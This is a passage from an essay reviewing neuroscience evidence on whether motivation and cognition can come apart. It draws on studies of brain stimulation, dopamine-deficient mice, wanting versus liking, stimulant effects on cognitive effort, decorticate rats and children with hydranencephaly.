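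The patients also had faster heartbeats and felt sensations in the chest and neck. According to HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?*, they felt none of this when Parvizi stimulated spots only five millimetres away, or when he falsely told them the current was on. So they probably weren't just reporting what they thought he wanted to hear.

The neurologist William Seeley told Quanta Magazine, for *Inside the Brain's Salience Network, the Will to Press On* (2013), that the patients had "a sense of the need to act, the need to endure". But the current added more than drive. The Conversation's *If at first you don't succeed* describes the result as anxiety combined with a strong willingness to overcome it. The patients also had at least a vague idea that trouble was coming, and it is hard to see how anyone could feel determined to get through something without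 one. They may have noticed their hearts pounding and thought of a storm to explain it.

We also have only the patients' descriptions as evidence. Researchers could test whether the current increases drive by giving patients a hard puzzle and measuring whether they work on it longer when the current is on. If so, researchers could also check whether the patients reasoned better or only for longer.

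### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Researchers can remove far more drive from an animal than they could ethically remove from a person. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (Zhou and Palmiter, 1995) describes mice bred so that their dopamine cells lack an enzyme needed to make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they hardly moved and stopped eating. *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice* (Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues, 1999) reports that they die at about three weeks old without treatment. They starve even with tasty food in the cage. Zhou and Palmiter's mice became more active and ate more than ordinary mice within minutes of an injection of levodopa, which replaces the missing dopamine.

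A mouse that starves beside its food seems to have lost nearly all motivation. It might still be able to learn where food is, but it can't show what it has learned if it doesn't move. Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, addressed this problem by testing the mice in two phases.

In the first phase, the researchers gave some of the mice caffeine, which gets these animals moving and eating without restoring their dopamine, and put them in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The mice chose an arm at random each time. When they chose the arm with food, they ate it, but they didn't become more likely to go there again, so they seemed to have learned nothing.

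In the second phase, Robinson's team gave the same mice levodopa before putting them in the maze. The mice preferred the correct arm on the first day. If they had learned nothing on caffeine, they should have started by guessing and improved slowly. So they must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine, but they didn't use this knowledge until they had some. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

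The caffeine makes this hard to interpret. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a comment published with the study, agrees that reward learning doesn't need dopamine, "at least, not in the brain of a caffeinated dopamine-deficient (DD) mutant mouse". Caffeine may act on cells in the striatum that also respond to dopamine, so it could have partly replaced dopamine. The mice also hadn't lost all motivation. They had lost the tendency to look for food, but they ate whatever they found, which suggests they still had some appetite.

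A second experiment had a different result. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (2006), Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues gave ten of these mice levodopa and trained them to press levers for food. Then they changed the rules so that only the lever under a blinking light worked. For 12 days, five mice took levodopa before each session and five took caffeine. The mice on levodopa learned to prefer the working lever, but the mice on caffeine didn't. For the next 12 days, all ten took levodopa. The mice that had been on caffeine took several days to learn to prefer the working lever, so they probably hadn't already known which one it was. They did learn somewhat faster than the first group had, so they may have learned something during the caffeine sessions.

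Robinson and colleagues suggest that the mice on caffeine may have reached the food too late to connect it with the lever. Mice with dopamine pressed the lever and reached the food within five seconds on average, while mice on caffeine pressed it, wandered about, and seemed to come across the food by accident. In the maze, a mouse only had to connect the food with the place where it was eating, so wandering would have mattered less.

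If this is right, drive helped the mice learn by getting them to the food in time. Learning would then depend causally on drive, and something else could take the place of drive, such as an experimenter who put the pellet in front of the mouse as soon as it pressed the lever. The same may be true of people. A man with no interest in his garden could understand why his roses were dying, but might never go out and look at them. The dose of caffeine may also have interfered with learning directly, for example by making the mice anxious.

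These mice don't show whether a mind could develop without ever having drive. Zhou and Palmiter found that the dopamine cells and their connections looked normal, so the wiring can form without dopamine. But the mice need levodopa to survive, and in the lever experiment they got a dose several hours after each session so that they could eat and drink. So they had spent part of every day wanting things, and the later dose may have helped them store what they had learned in the session.

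Dopamine is also not the same as motivation. Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, in *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice*, found that mice without dopamine could learn to prefer a place where they had received morphine, and showed this preference when given only caffeine. An animal that returns to a place because something good happened there seems to want something. So a mouse without dopamine may still have wants, though weak or unusual ones.

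### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge developed the distinction between wanting and liking that Robinson's team used. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* he recalls that until the late 1980s he thought the two always went together. Like most of his colleagues, he believed that dopamine produced pleasure. To measure pleasure, he put sugar solution in rats' mouths and watched their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do. He expected rats without dopamine to lick their lips less, but they licked them as much as ever, even though they no longer tried to get food.

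Berridge concluded that dopamine is for "wanting", a word he uses in a narrower sense than usual. When a hungry rat smells food, dopamine turns the smell from information into what he and a colleague call "an attractive, and wanted incentive that can grab attention". Someone who has firmly decided to quit smoking may feel this pull when a stranger lights a cigarette. The pull is one kind of motivation, as this report uses the term, and people can feel it without intending to act on it.

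His theory also helps explain addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that if dopamine caused pleasure, addicts should then enjoy their drugs more and might need less of them, but nobody thinks this happens.

If dopamine produces wanting but not liking, adding it should increase only wanting. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) tested this on mice with 70 per cent more dopamine than normal in the gaps between their nerve cells. On a runway that led to a sweet reward, they set off sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and turned back less often. But they didn't show more signs of pleasure than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

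Electrical stimulation can produce much stronger drive. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that plays a large part in reward. The rats will run uphill over hurdles or cross an electrified grid to reach a lever that turns on the current, and some press it for 24 hours or more until they collapse. The review also repeats an unpublished story about a monkey that wouldn't let go of its switch. The experimenter couldn't pull it away, so a mechanic at the air-force base rigged up an aeroplane's landing-gear motor to do it. The current gave the rats a new goal, and they used skills they already had to reach it.

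None of these experiments removed cognition, but they separate motivation from affect, since an animal's drive can change a great deal while its pleasure apparently stays the same. That makes Sinhababu's Neutrals easier to believe in. However, researchers inferred the pleasure from facial expressions, and rats make many of the same expressions after surgeons have disconnected everything above the brainstem. An animal may therefore be able to lick its lips at sugar without enjoying it.

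### Paying people to think

The man in the stamp example stopped checking the catalogue as his wants faded. A drug that increased his wants, or made effort bother him less, should get him thinking again. Westbrook et al. (2020) tested roughly this prediction in *Dopamine promotes cognitive effort by biasing the benefits versus costs*.

According to FoundMyFitness, a health website, 50 healthy adults took a placebo, 20 milligrams of methylphenidate (the stimulant sold as Ritalin) and 400 milligrams of sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, on three separate days. They watched a series of items and said whether each one matched the item a certain number of steps back, a task that gets harder as that number goes up. They chose between an easy version for less money and a harder version for more. If a participant is equally willing to do the easy version for €1.40 and the hard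 one for €2, she needs an extra 60 cents to take on the additional mental effort.

The harder the version, the less willing people were to do it. But people whose caudate nucleus, the region where the professor had most of his damage, could make more dopamine were more willing. Methylphenidate also made people more willing, especially those who made less dopamine. So did sulpiride, which is surprising because it blocks dopamine receptors. At modest doses, though, it may increase how much dopamine cells release.

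In Russell and Wefald's formula, a larger benefit and a smaller cost have the same effect, so greater willingness alone doesn't show which one the drugs changed. Walton and Bouret's review, *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* (2019), concludes that dopamine mainly signals future reward and responds less to the expected cost of effort. *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure* (2020) favours the other explanation, that the drug lowers the cost of mental work. It also reports the largest effect in people who made more dopamine, the opposite of Westbrook's result, so we can't yet predict whom the drug will help most.

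Dopamine can affect how willing people are to make an effort. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* reports that people with Parkinson's disease avoid demanding mental tasks less when they take medication that acts on dopamine, even without the offer of a reward.

It is difficult to change how willing people are to think without also changing how well they think. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch et al., 2025) found that dopamine can improve memory and learning as well as make people less sensitive to effort. Someone who finds a task easier will accept less money to do it. So these experiments support the view that drive affects how much people choose to think, but they can't show that drive has no effect on how well people think. The participants were also healthy people with plenty of wants, so a small change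 in their willingness doesn't show what would happen if they had no wants.

### Rats without a cortex

Researchers can look for motivation without reasoning by removing an animal's neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that mammals rely on for planning and flexible problem solving. This is the closest they can come to removing cognition. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that rats that have lost nearly all of their neocortex still eat, groom, swim, find their way about and fight, though often at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Rats that have lost more than 95 per cent of it can still mate.

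In experiments by Jaak Panksepp and by Sergio Pellis in the 1990s, young rats that had lost their cortex soon after birth also play-fought, although not quite as other rats do. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* that the winning rat may give up its advantage so that the other can attack. To play this way, a rat has to keep track of what its partner is doing.

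This is good evidence that wanting food, mates and company doesn't depend on the neocortex. A reflex might explain why a rat swallows food already in its mouth, but it can't easily explain why a rat goes looking for food or for another rat to play with.

Removing the cortex from rats provides much weaker evidence of motivation without cognition, because the rats can still see, smell, find their way around and learn that a simple signal means food. According to the same review, they mainly lose the ability to learn about places and contexts. The operation also spares the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the midbrain, which help animals choose between actions, and it may leave small pieces of cortex. If surgeons operate on newborn rats, the remaining tissue has weeks to take on new functions.

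### Children born with almost no cortex

A few children are born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres should be. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that many of these children are conscious and have preferences, although doctors have often assumed that they are in a vegetative state.

*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of studying them. He joined an internet group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 messages and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he spent a week with five families and filmed four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old. He reported that they smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and fussed and arched their backs when they weren't. They responded differently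 to familiar people, and some had a favourite toy, tune or video. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on toys they liked. Alan Shewmon and his colleagues had earlier examined four such children and judged all of them conscious.

A child who presses a switch to hear a favourite tune seems to want to hear it. If she has almost no cortex and can't follow a story or plan an outing, she may be the closest human example of someone who wants things but can hardly reason. But there are several reasons to doubt this.

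Many of these children have some cortex left, often at the back or underside of the brain, and the amount varies. A child with a working patch of cortex might use it to recognise her mother's voice. Merker's observations would be more convincing if the children with the least cortex had preferences as clear as the others'.

Their brains may also have developed differently because the damage happened before birth. In most people, each hemisphere represents the opposite half of the visual field. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that a person born with only one hemisphere can develop maps of both halves in it. The brainstem is far less adaptable than a hemisphere, but it might still have taken on functions the cortex normally performs. So even if these children want things without a cortex, an adult who lost her cortex might not.

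The hardest problem is deciding what the behaviour means. Parents know their children better than a visiting doctor does and see them at their best, but they hope to find signs of recognition. Merker chose which messages to keep, and he didn't test the children under controlled conditions. A smile may be a reflex, and a child may calm down at a familiar voice without preferring it to others. Published descriptions also disagree about what such children can do. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* says that they can't move, but it mentions an argument that they respond with different emotions to their main carer and to strangers.

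Merker infers from such evidence that the upper brainstem can support consciousness by itself. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* says that the evidence doesn't rule this out, but calls it a minority view, since most researchers think the upper brainstem makes consciousness possible without producing it. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* is more critical, saying that Merker relied too much on the movements of decorticate rats and children with hydranencephaly, because such movements needn't involve any experience. Even if this criticism is right, these children could have wants, since motivation in the broad sense used here doesn't require experience.

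On Merker's own theory, these children are also poor examples of pure motivation. He thinks the upper brainstem brings together what an animal perceives, what it needs and what it might do. On this account, the child who wants her tune also has some cognition, because she can recognise the tune and has learned what the switch does. Her motivation and cognition both depend on the same small part of the brain.

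### Whether learning in a maze is reasoning

A mouse that remembers which arm of a maze has food is using cognition, but it may not be reasoning. *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* describes a simple kind of learning, called model-free, in which a good result raises the value of whatever the animal did. This lets the animal respond quickly but makes it inflexible. Suppose a rat has learned to turn left for food, and then eats the same food elsewhere and becomes ill. If it relies on model-free learning, it will still turn left, because turning left has not yet led to a bad result. A rat that knows where the left arm leads can work out that it should stay away.

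The mice in Robinson's maze might have remembered which side the food was on, or they might have acquired a tendency to turn that way, which had no effect until they got dopamine. The experiment doesn't show which kind of learning they used, and neither would be reasoning.

The two-phase design also can't show that a mouse reasoned without drive. Researchers restore the mouse's drive before they test what it knows, so the test can show that it stored something without dopamine. But if the mouse had to combine two facts to find the food, it could do so after the levodopa took effect, even if it solved the problem on the first day. Researchers would need a sign of inference that doesn't require the mouse to seek anything, such as surprise when food turns up where it had reason not to expect any. The film test was an attempt to find such a sign in unresponsive patients.

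The mice and rats do form a rough double dissociation:

| Animals | Seek food | Learn where things are |
|---|---|---|
| Mice without dopamine, on caffeine | Not reliably | Yes, in the maze |
| Rats without most of their neocortex | Yes | Poorly |

This comparison of mice and rats is better evidence than the cases of LD and the salesman in one respect, because researchers chose what to remove. But it uses different species and different tests, so it doesn't meet Shallice's standard either. It also separates only one part of motivation, seeking rewards, from one part of cognition, learning about places. The mice still ate, and the rats could still tell food from sawdust.
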